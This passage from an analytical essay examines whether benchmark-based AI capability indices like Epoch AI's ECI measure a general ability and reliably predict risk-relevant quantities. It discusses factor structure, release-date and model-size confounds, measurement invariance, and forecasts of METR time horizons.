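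Krakauer also finds signs of trade-offs between abilities. After he subtracted PC1 from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction accounts for most of this. PC1 weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero, and five such remainders must have an average correlation of about −0.25. But the subtraction doesn't explain why competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. These correlations suggest two smaller groups of abilities.

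### Deep or contingent

A dominant factor can be a real statistical pattern even if no single capacity inside the models causes it. Krakauer borrows this distinction from psychology, where psychometric *g* is the pattern in test scores and psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes the pattern.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores would still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

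The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Neither is conclusive, because training on specialised tasks might also improve performance elsewhere.

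A cleaner test would check whether scores still follow the general factor on a benchmark of an unusual task that no developer had trained for. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for a given model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, so the candidates for this test are a biased sample.

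### Correlation from overlapping skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate strongly without any general ability. In his sampling model, the mind consists of many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random subset of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements and every test uses 600. A model's score on a test is the sum of its values on those 600 elements. Two tests share 360 elements on average (60% of 600). If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 600, and the covariance between the tests is 360. The correlation is therefore 360/600, or 0.6. In general, if each test uses a fraction p of N elements, the correlation is p²N/(pN), which is p.

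PC1 would explain 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64%, of the variance in ten tests of this kind. That is close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though these hypothetical tests draw on a thousand separate abilities and no general one. An index of them would still work well, because a new test that drew on the same pool of abilities would correlate with the old ones just as strongly.

For the model to match Epoch AI's median of 0.73, each benchmark would have to use 73% of all the elements. That much overlap may be plausible for language models, since nearly every benchmark requires them to understand English, follow instructions and keep track of a long text.

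### Correlation from release dates

Time can produce the same pattern. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a trend that depends only on the model's release date and a deviation that is independent for every model and benchmark. Across the models in the sample, the trend has a standard deviation of 15 points and the deviations have a standard deviation of 5. Two benchmarks share only the trend, so their covariance is 15², or 225. Each has a variance of 15² + 5², or 250. Their correlation is therefore 225/250, or 0.9, and PC1 would explain 91% of the variance in a battery of ten benchmarks.

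Among models released on the same day, however, the correlation would be zero. The index would show how recent a model was but not how it compared with its contemporaries, so a risk analyst could learn as much from its release date.

Real data contain some of this effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations. Its scores for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank the later model higher. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

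The tendency of newer models to score higher on every benchmark explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. Krakauer fitted a straight line over time to each of five benchmarks and kept only the deviations from it. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in the individual benchmarks, and removing it lowered the share of variance explained by the first principal component (PC1) from 90% to 77%. But models that scored above the trend on one benchmark still tended to score above it on the others. The deviations had an average correlation of 0.71, compared with about zero if the time trend were the only cause. If general ability grows over time, removing the trend also removes some of the variation due to general ability, so 77% may be too low for these 19 models.

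### Is the factor only model size?

The factor may also measure model size, a possibility that Kearns examined most closely. The thesis uses 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. The logarithm of model size, measured by the number of parameters, accounted for 47% of the variation in that dominant factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for scale and that it is a mistake to treat it as a capability.

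The proposed replacement, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Each model has several capabilities, and each capability depends on the logarithm of size plus a deviation of its own. The capabilities then determine the task scores, with a separate error for every task. Kearns also corrected the scores for guessing and for the bends in the sigmoid, with

ln((score − c)/(1 − score)),

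where c is the success rate from guessing. On a task with two options, a score of 75% becomes 0.

Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One covers simple counting and parsing and improves even in fairly small models. Another covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes and improves at larger sizes. The last covers long chains of steps and appears mostly in the largest models.

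Including size improved the fit on the Akaike information criterion, lowering it from 222,038 to 218,743. The criterion falls when a model makes the data more probable and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The version with size did slightly worse on measures of how closely the model reproduces the correlations. For example, the comparative fit index fell from 0.984 to 0.978.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task from the lower four-fifths. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model, 1.47 with principal components in the style of observational scaling laws, and 3.56 with size alone. The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks.

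That advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. The advantage also depends heavily on one task, which asks when a person could have visited a place. Without that task, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

The case that the factor is only model size is even weaker. When Kearns applied the score correction without including size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split came from the correction rather than from separating size from ability. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original factor, and the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size from every task. Some of the smaller factors may come from response patterns such as always answering "Yes", which distorted scores on the same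 benchmark in the study that mapped models and questions.

General ability could still be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Children's reading improves with age, but a reading test still measures reading. If larger models are better at most things because they are larger, then size is a cause of general ability. Other studies find a weaker link with size. Size explained about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, with diminishing returns. Beaty and colleagues' creativity score had a correlation of 0.69 with total parameters but only 0.37 with the parameters a model uses for each word, which are fewer than the total in models that activate only some of their parts at a time.

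### When a developer changes the recipe

These explanations all predict that most scores will rise together as long as developers keep making models larger in the same way. Their predictions differ when a developer changes how it trains its models.

In an early example, Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated positively with all three factors across 29 models, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.70. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated at +0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling, the skill of predicting ordinary text. The models differed in other ways too, so tuning may not have caused all of this. But the results are consistent with scaling improving every ability and a new training method improving some at the expense of others.

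If benchmark scores reflect one general ability, a risk analyst doesn't need to know much about why a new model's index rose, because whatever raised the index also raised the ability behind the risk. A curve relating the index to risk in older models should therefore hold for the new one.

Thomson's model predicts that gains on one test partly transfer to others. If a developer improves all 600 elements of one test by one unit each, that test gains 600 points and a typical other test, which shares 360 of those elements, gains 360. If the developer improves only the 240 elements that a second test doesn't use, the first test gains 240 points and the second gains nothing. The general factor doesn't distinguish the two cases until someone runs the second test.

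If benchmark scores reflect several abilities that can improve separately, the index becomes misleading when one improves without the others. For example, an index might weight 40 benchmarks equally, ten of which test agentic work. If a developer trains a model heavily on agentic tasks and raises its performance on those ten by the equivalent of 20 index points, while the other 30 stay the same, the index rises by about five points, or four months of progress at the recent pace. A risk curve tied to the index would then overstate the model's gain in biological knowledge, which hasn't changed, and greatly understate its gain in agentic ability.

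If the factor mostly reflects model size, a curve fitted when size drove the scores might not hold for models that reached the same index value in another way, such as by reasoning for longer. The data don't yet show which of these descriptions is most accurate, so an analyst should measure a risk parameter again after a major change in training, even if the index has barely moved.

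## Does a given score mean the same thing across years and model families?

A curve that relates a risk parameter to an index depends on the distances between models' scores, and those distances are much less certain than the ranking. Two versions of an index can rank every model the same way and still lead to different risk estimates.

### Order and distance

Suppose an analyst has measured how often four models deceive their users and wants to predict the rate for a fifth, stronger model. Suppose also that two capability scales give identical scores up to 150, but above that, the distances between scores are twice as large on scale 2 as on scale 1.

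| | Measured rate | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 130 | 130 |
| Model B | 2% | 140 | 140 |
| Model C | 4% | 150 | 150 |
| Model D | 8% | 160 | 170 |
| Model E | – | 170 | 190 |
| Fitted slope (logits per point) | | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Predicted rate for model E | | 15% | 22% |

The analyst fits a straight line to the logits of the four measured rates. The slope is lower on scale 2 because the last doubling of the rate takes 20 points instead of 10. But model E is also further from the other models on scale 2, and the predicted rate rises from 15% to 22%. Both scales rank the models in the same order (rank correlation 1), so comparing rankings would not reveal the problem.

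Only an uneven stretch changes the prediction. Doubling every distance on scale 1 would halve the slope and leave the prediction at 15%, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather forecast. An uneven stretch matters less when a new model falls between two tested ones, because the tested models' rates limit how far off a sensible curve can be. But the models that risk analysts worry about most are usually stronger than any already tested.

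### A price index that hung on six benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found this problem in real data while measuring how fast AI prices fell between January 2025 and July 2026. New models tend to cost about as much as the models they surpass, so a fair comparison has to hold capability constant. Zhu estimated a capability value, θ, for 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The formula resembles the ECI's, and the two sets of values have a rank correlation of 0.93. Zhu then fitted

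ln(price) = α + βθ + δₜ,

where β is the increase in log price for each extra unit of capability, and δₜ is the price level in month t for a model of fixed capability. Averaging over the models on sale gives the change from one month to the next:

change in δ = change in average ln(price) − β × change in average θ.

The last term depends on the capability scale. List prices rose over the period by 0.07 a year in logs, so all of the estimated fall came from β multiplied by the rise in capability.

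Ten benchmarks served as anchors linking early models to recent ones. Zhu found that six of them worked differently for models released in different years. Contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, could cause this. Refitting the scale without those six barely changed the ranking of the 496 models compared (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the price index a great deal.

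| | All ten anchors | Six dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average capability (standard deviations) | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Median β | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Annual fall in log price | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Annual fall in per cent | 59% | 32% |

The difference of 0.51 log points a year has a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.74, but this calculation assumes that every capability estimate is exact. When Zhu pulled imprecise estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, the difference fell to 0.40. Zhu's planned method was to repeat the analysis with 20 plausible capability values per model. It gave a difference of 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, which doesn't establish that dropping the benchmarks mattered. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. The list of suspect benchmarks came from the same study, so the result measures how much the index depends on them but doesn't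 prove contamination.

Replacing the log price in Zhu's equation with the logit of a misbehaviour rate gives a risk regression, in which β is the slope of the risk curve. That slope could be just as sensitive to the choice of anchors.

The plausible-value method also has a bias that risk analysts could easily repeat. Zhu drew the values from benchmark scores without using prices, which weakened the link between price and capability and cut β to a median of 0.61 times its original size. An analyst who regresses misbehaviour on index values drawn at random from published credible intervals would tend to understate the slope in the same way.

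### Does capability have a natural unit?

Some critics doubt that there is one right way to space models on a capability scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that the sigmoid determines the distances between models on the ECI, and that other curves can fit the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% had an R-squared of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the sigmoid. A rise from 88% to 98% is almost as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 88% under the sigmoid, but about a quarter as large under the straight line.

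Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks and a different curve would not change the broad picture. The greater worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. The ECI began to rise faster in mid-2024, around the time that reasoning models and many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the fit already accounts for the difference.

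Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, but other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, or six to seven ECI points at Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling.

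One reply to the objection is to tie the scale to something countable. An ECI of 150 corresponds to expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If someone stretched the scale, the model's index value would change but its expected scores would not, so an analyst could base the risk estimate on those scores. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same difficulty, also favors measures of real quantities, such as time horizons or how much faster people work with AI help. Lewis answers that equal steps in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly need not be equal steps in the ability the questions are meant to test.

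That answer weakens claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, but it matters less for risk estimates. To estimate risk, an analyst needs a stable predictor, and the curve linking it to risk can take whatever shape fits the data. Extrapolation is still unsafe, even with countable units. A straight line fitted to expected scores and one fitted to their logits may agree closely for the models already tested but diverge for stronger ones, and results from weaker models can't show which line to trust.

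### Questions that are harder for one group

Even a well-spaced scale would mislead if equal scores meant different things for different groups of models. The requirement that they mean the same thing is called measurement invariance. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies it to two versions of a test, whose scores are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI models, warns against assuming invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

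Researchers usually check for it one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. In the two-parameter formula, this adds a term for the group:

P = σ(a(θ − b − γg)),

where g is 1 for one model family and 0 for the other, and γ is the extra difficulty that the first family faces. A common check, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts models into bands by estimated ability and compares the families' odds of success within each band. Here are invented results for one question:

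| Ability band | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 right | 4 of 20 right |
| High | 16 of 20 right | 8 of 10 right |
| All models | 60% right | 40% right |

Family A does better overall only because more of its models are in the high band. Both families have a success rate of 20% in the low band and 80% in the high band, so the question shows no DIF. If only 5 of family B's 10 high-band models had answered correctly, the odds of a correct answer in that band would be 1 to 1 for family B and 4 to 1 for family A, which would suggest DIF.

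Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested 398 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench for differential item functioning (DIF). A request shows DIF if models from different families have the same overall tendency to refuse but differ in how likely they are to refuse that request. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and used 5,000 simulated datasets without DIF to set the threshold for flagging a difference. When they matched models on a single refusal score, 13 requests showed DIF. They then scored direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text separately, and only one request still showed DIF when they matched models within each type.

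The drop suggests that much of the apparent difference between developers came from combining several tendencies into one score. But Stewart and colleagues note that the narrower scores come from the same requests as the test, so they can absorb real differences between developers. Models from one developer are also closely related, so the 21 and 11 models are weaker evidence than the same numbers of unrelated models would be.

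*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used far more data on capability benchmarks, with at least 1,823 models per benchmark from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. After adjusting for ability on many dimensions, Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark's questions that differed least between families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then used those questions to rank models from uploaders whose results were not used in the selection.

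The new rankings agreed closely with the old ones, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. Among pairs that initially scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when Zheng and Yang picked the same number of questions at random. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, reversals were no more common than with random questions. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so averaging over many benchmarks should cancel some of these effects. A small lead of one family over another is still weak evidence of which is more capable.

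Differences between release years may be harder to average away. Zhu's test by year flagged six of the nine anchors with enough data, including GPQA Diamond, which fixes the origin and unit of the scale. A similar test by developer flagged three of ten, two of them narrowly. Contamination may not explain the results by year, because release years differ in other ways too. A direct comparison of models released before and after a benchmark's publication was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, because almost every model came out afterwards.

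If contamination is the cause, it could stretch the scale without much changing the order of the models. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, raising a model's score from 60% to 70% raises the implied index value by 2.2 points. When contamination raises scores across a whole generation of models, the gap between them and the previous generation grows.

### The same questions in other languages

Translating questions is another way to test whether their properties carry over. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. They fitted IRT separately in each language and measured how similar the order of the questions was across languages, on a scale from 0 (no more similar than chance) to 1 (identical).

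On the mathematics problems, the two-parameter formula gave an agreement of 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for slope. Agreement on the guessing parameter, which requires the three-parameter formula, was 0.41. Within a single language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so noise alone can't explain the low agreement on slope.

Dhar and colleagues then tested each question for DIF relative to English, using the questions with the most stable difficulty to put the languages on one scale. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, beyond what the language's overall difficulty would explain. Swahili had the highest share of such questions on general knowledge, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics, at 63%.

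All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation changes the questions, whereas comparing model families does not. Still, the weak agreement on slopes is a concern for the ECI, because a benchmark's weight in it rises with the square of its slope. If slopes varied as much between families as between languages, weights that suited one family could suit another poorly.

### When a refit moves old scores

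An index value can also change after an analyst has used it, because Epoch AI refits all its data together.

Adding benchmarks changes how much each ability counts toward the index. Suppose a model's existing scores imply an index value of 150, and its scores on a new group of difficult coding benchmarks imply 160. If the new group carries 20% of the weight, the model's index value rises to 152. The same refit lowers the value of a model that is weak at coding, so the gap between the two values changes even though neither model has changed.

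When new data changes the estimates for the ECI's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, other models' scores change too. If the raw gap between the anchors widened by 10%, the ECI would still show it as 20 points, and a model at 170 whose raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not changed would drop to about 166. An analyst can avoid errors by refitting the risk curve to the new values, but reading a new value off the old curve would give the wrong risk. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the calibration points. Artificial Analysis rescales its index whenever it revises the benchmarks, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses its own one-factor scale, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at zero.

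Keeping each model's best score on a benchmark pushes scores up, because another run can raise the best score but never lower it. If repeated runs of the same model vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best of five runs is on average about 3.5 points higher than a single run.

Zhu's scale guards against some of this drift by fitting the anchor benchmarks first, then holding their difficulties and slopes fixed while adding the rest. New benchmarks with few scores can't distort the older part of the scale, but an error in an anchor benchmark affects every model's score. An analyst can test how much a risk estimate depends on particular benchmarks by refitting both the index and the risk curve with different benchmarks left out and comparing the predicted risks.

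## How well does the index predict performance on tasks outside the battery?

An index can have a stable scale and still predict nothing beyond the benchmarks used to build it. Tests of its predictive power vary greatly in difficulty. The easiest is to fill in a missing score for a model that has taken most of the benchmarks, using a benchmark that other models have taken. Predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the battery altogether is harder. The hardest test is forward prediction, where the task is of a new kind and the model comes from a new family or is more capable than any tested before. Estimating the risk from a new model usually requires forward prediction.

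BenchPress predicts missing benchmark scores fairly well, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098 for the ECI's formula, or a typical error of about 10 points. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

A benchmark inside the battery also correlates with the index partly because its own scores go into it. Even if ten benchmarks were uncorrelated with each other, each would correlate at 0.32 with their average. A benchmark that starts outside the battery can also be added later. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had started tracking 13 more benchmarks and that seven of them also feed into the ECI. A test of the index against one of those seven should use ECI values from before that benchmark was added, because current values partly depend on its scores.

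### From capability to time horizon

The best-known use of the ECI to predict something outside its battery is predicting the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by timing experts, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

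Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its estimated capability. They fitted it on a random 60% of the models in METR's data, tested it on the other 40%, and got an R-squared of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Of the 38 in the battery, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, which was too few for a test. The other 18 had a median R-squared of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software tasks like many of METR's, had a negative R-squared, so it did worse than guessing the average.

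The index's advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. The comparison had roughly 26 models, which left about ten for the test. With ten models, an R-squared of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.96, which includes the median for single benchmarks. The random split also let the researchers predict older models from newer ones. Capability and time horizon both rise with release date, which inflates their agreement.

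The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is capability on the original scale, before the conversion to ECI points. One ECI point is about 0.042 of these units, so the horizon doubles every 4.5 points or so. The table compares the formula with METR's measurements. The measured values for the last three models come from a forum post by tdko, and the capability of Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from converting the 144.6 that Epoch AI lists for its March 2025 version.

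| Model | Formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |
| o3 | 108 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 minutes | 39 minutes |

An R-squared of 0.85 allows errors of a factor of two in either direction because the line covers models whose horizons run from minutes or less to hours. The errors also compound when an analyst compares developers. The formula gives Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly twice the horizon of Claude Opus 4, but METR measured Gemini's horizon at about half of Opus 4's. Differences in settings or versions may explain some of this gap (METR tested a June preview of Gemini), but one would normally expect a later version to do better.

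### Errors that follow the developer

A residual is the gap between a model's actual score and its predicted score. On some benchmarks, the residuals of one developer's models tend to have the same sign, so averaging over those models doesn't shrink the error the way it would if the residuals were pure noise.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini scored higher than predicted and Claude scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic has optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The errors in the time-horizon table are consistent with that interpretation, but two models are too few to give it much support.

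Developers may tune their models to the benchmarks they publicise, which would make an index built from those benchmarks overstate performance on other tasks. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing nine benchmarks that had appeared in a frontier developer's own reports with ten that had not, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, or about three ECI points, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the average p-value was 0.22). The study therefore found no clear sign of inflation, though with so few benchmarks it could easily have missed a moderate amount.

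### Sixteen questions, 112 tasks

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on left-out tasks. The researchers built a dataset called WILD, which contains the answers of 65 models to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They randomly split the models into 55 for calibration and 10 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. For each test model, they used its answers on one group of tasks to predict its success rate on tasks from another group.

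The formula is a version of multidimensional IRT. Each model has a general ability that affects its performance on every question, plus three further abilities that matter more on some questions than on others. The fitting criterion also rewards good predictions from the general ability alone, which keeps the estimates steady when a model has answered only a few questions. The program picks whichever new question would most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions.

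After 16 questions, the average error across 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 it was below 6. Part of that error is noise in the measured success rates, because the researchers estimated each one from only 128 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, chance alone can produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

The three extra abilities improved the predictions, but much of the accuracy came from the general one. When the program had to choose all its questions in advance, a formula with a single ability predicted about as well as the one with all four if there were fewer than 32 questions. The four-ability formula had a larger advantage when the program could adapt its choices to the answers. Spreading a fixed number of questions over more tasks also improved the predictions, which gives some support to the broad batteries that the indices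 use. Some questions take 60 times as many tokens as others. By weighing information against token use, the program reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

The tasks were "held out" only from the test model. The 55 calibration models had already answered every question in the 112 tasks. Their answers showed how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on, and the program used this information to choose which questions to ask. The random division could also put closely related models in both the calibration and test groups. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over to them. Krumdick and colleagues show that a few answers can place a new model on known tasks, but a risk analyst would have much less calibration data for a dangerous task that few models have attempted.

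### Describing the task instead of the population

One way around this limit is to work out what a task demands by reading it, without waiting for many models to attempt it. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", does this with 18 abilities defined by experts, such as attention, comprehension, reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. Each ability has a rubric that defines levels of demand, and every question is rated on all 18. A model's success rates at the different levels make up its ability profile. The method predicts whether the model will solve a new question by comparing this profile with the question's demands.

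The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models. The average AUC was 0.82 for new questions from tasks the method had seen and 0.80 for questions from tasks it had not. The drop for each model was only 0.02 to 0.05. This is encouraging for left-out benchmarks, because the method did not need other models' answers to rate the new questions.

It is less clear whether 18 numbers predict better than one. The Rasch formula, with a single ability per model, reached 0.83 on left-out answers in HELM, but it used question difficulties estimated from other models, and the questions and models differed from those in the ADeLe study. The ADeLe Team argue that one dimension has limited predictive power and name the ECI as an example. Their figures for individual models don't include a single-number prediction on the same questions for comparison, and none of the 15 models is newer than early 2025.

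Their objection to factor analysis is stronger. A factor can only explain differences between models, so the analysis can't find an ability that every model in the sample has or that every model lacks. If no current model could plan a month-long project, for example, that skill would not show up in any of today's components, and an index fitted to today's scores couldn't indicate when it might appear.

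### Forecasts from early 2025

Dated forecasts test forward prediction most directly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first compared several predictors on past data. Using 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the older models and predicted the newer models' scores. To avoid circularity, they calculated PC1 without the target benchmark and used only data available at the time. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points using PC1 and 8.0 using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. It was 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date.

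Forecasters have to estimate a future model's capability from a trend. For the best models of each period, predicting PC1 from release date and then the benchmark score from PC1 gave an error of 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from release date. Estimating general capability first therefore helped, though few models counted as the best of their period and some test periods lasted only two months.

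For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues switched from PC1 to Elo because many leading models lacked the benchmark scores that PC1 requires. The two measures are related (R-squared 0.74) but not interchangeable, so the results are more relevant to general capability measures as a class than to benchmark indices. The forecasts below assume the best available agent software.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% (95% interval) | Outcome |
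|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | About 81% in January, 94% in April |
| Cybench | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Near the maximum by April |

The software forecast was good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%, six points below the forecast for January. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a month after the date forecast for reaching 90%.

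The forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, was less accurate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview essentially saturates it. Models therefore reached that level at least eight months earlier than the central forecast, at or before the early end of the 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came mostly from before reasoning models and that progress might be faster than forecast. The same method, applied to the same trend in general capability, thus gave a roughly correct forecast for one skill and a much too late one for another.

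They also forecast that a simple agent program with no special tuning would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench by January 2026. Published scores mostly come from stronger set-ups, so they aren't a fair test of those figures. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it.

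### Forecasting the time horizon of new models

Analysts have also used indices to forecast time horizons ahead of METR's measurements. In December 2025, Aigazine reported that Epoch AI had used the ECI to predict 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from a relation with an R-squared of 0.92. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, nearly twice the prediction. METR's first 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so the prediction was not clearly wrong. But it was below METR's figure, as the earlier formula's prediction was for Claude Opus 4.

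Two forecasts of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon fitted the data on earlier models even better but disagreed more. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, related IRT capability scores to time horizons for 14 reasoning-era models, with an R-squared of 0.977, and predicted 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version of the index that Anthropic fits partly to its own benchmarks. It predicted 40.3 hours, two and a half times as long, with an R-squared above 0.99. Mythos Preview was outside the range of models used to fit either forecast.

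METR could not reliably measure Mythos Preview's time horizon, which was above 16 hours. It treats any horizon above that length as unreliable because very few of its tasks take a person more than 16 hours, and the longest takes about 30. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, is shorter and easier to measure. The AECI forecast of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

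METR had tested an early version of the model, while the AECI value described the version that Anthropic announced in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* suggests that this could explain what looks like a clear miss, since AISI had found a substantial difference between the versions on cybersecurity tests. The post also repeated the forecast after Anthropic apparently recalculated the AECI from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The 80% forecast fell to 4.6 hours and the 50% forecast to 33.8 hours, although the model had not changed.

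### Cybersecurity and the general score

A general index can also miss a skill that the battery hardly tests. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI values despite being very capable in their own field. To study single fields, it calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI estimates models' mathematics capabilities from their mathematics scores alone. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the capabilities. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160, but less well on the rest of the battery. The general battery contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 and fits all the benchmarks together before estimating the domain values.

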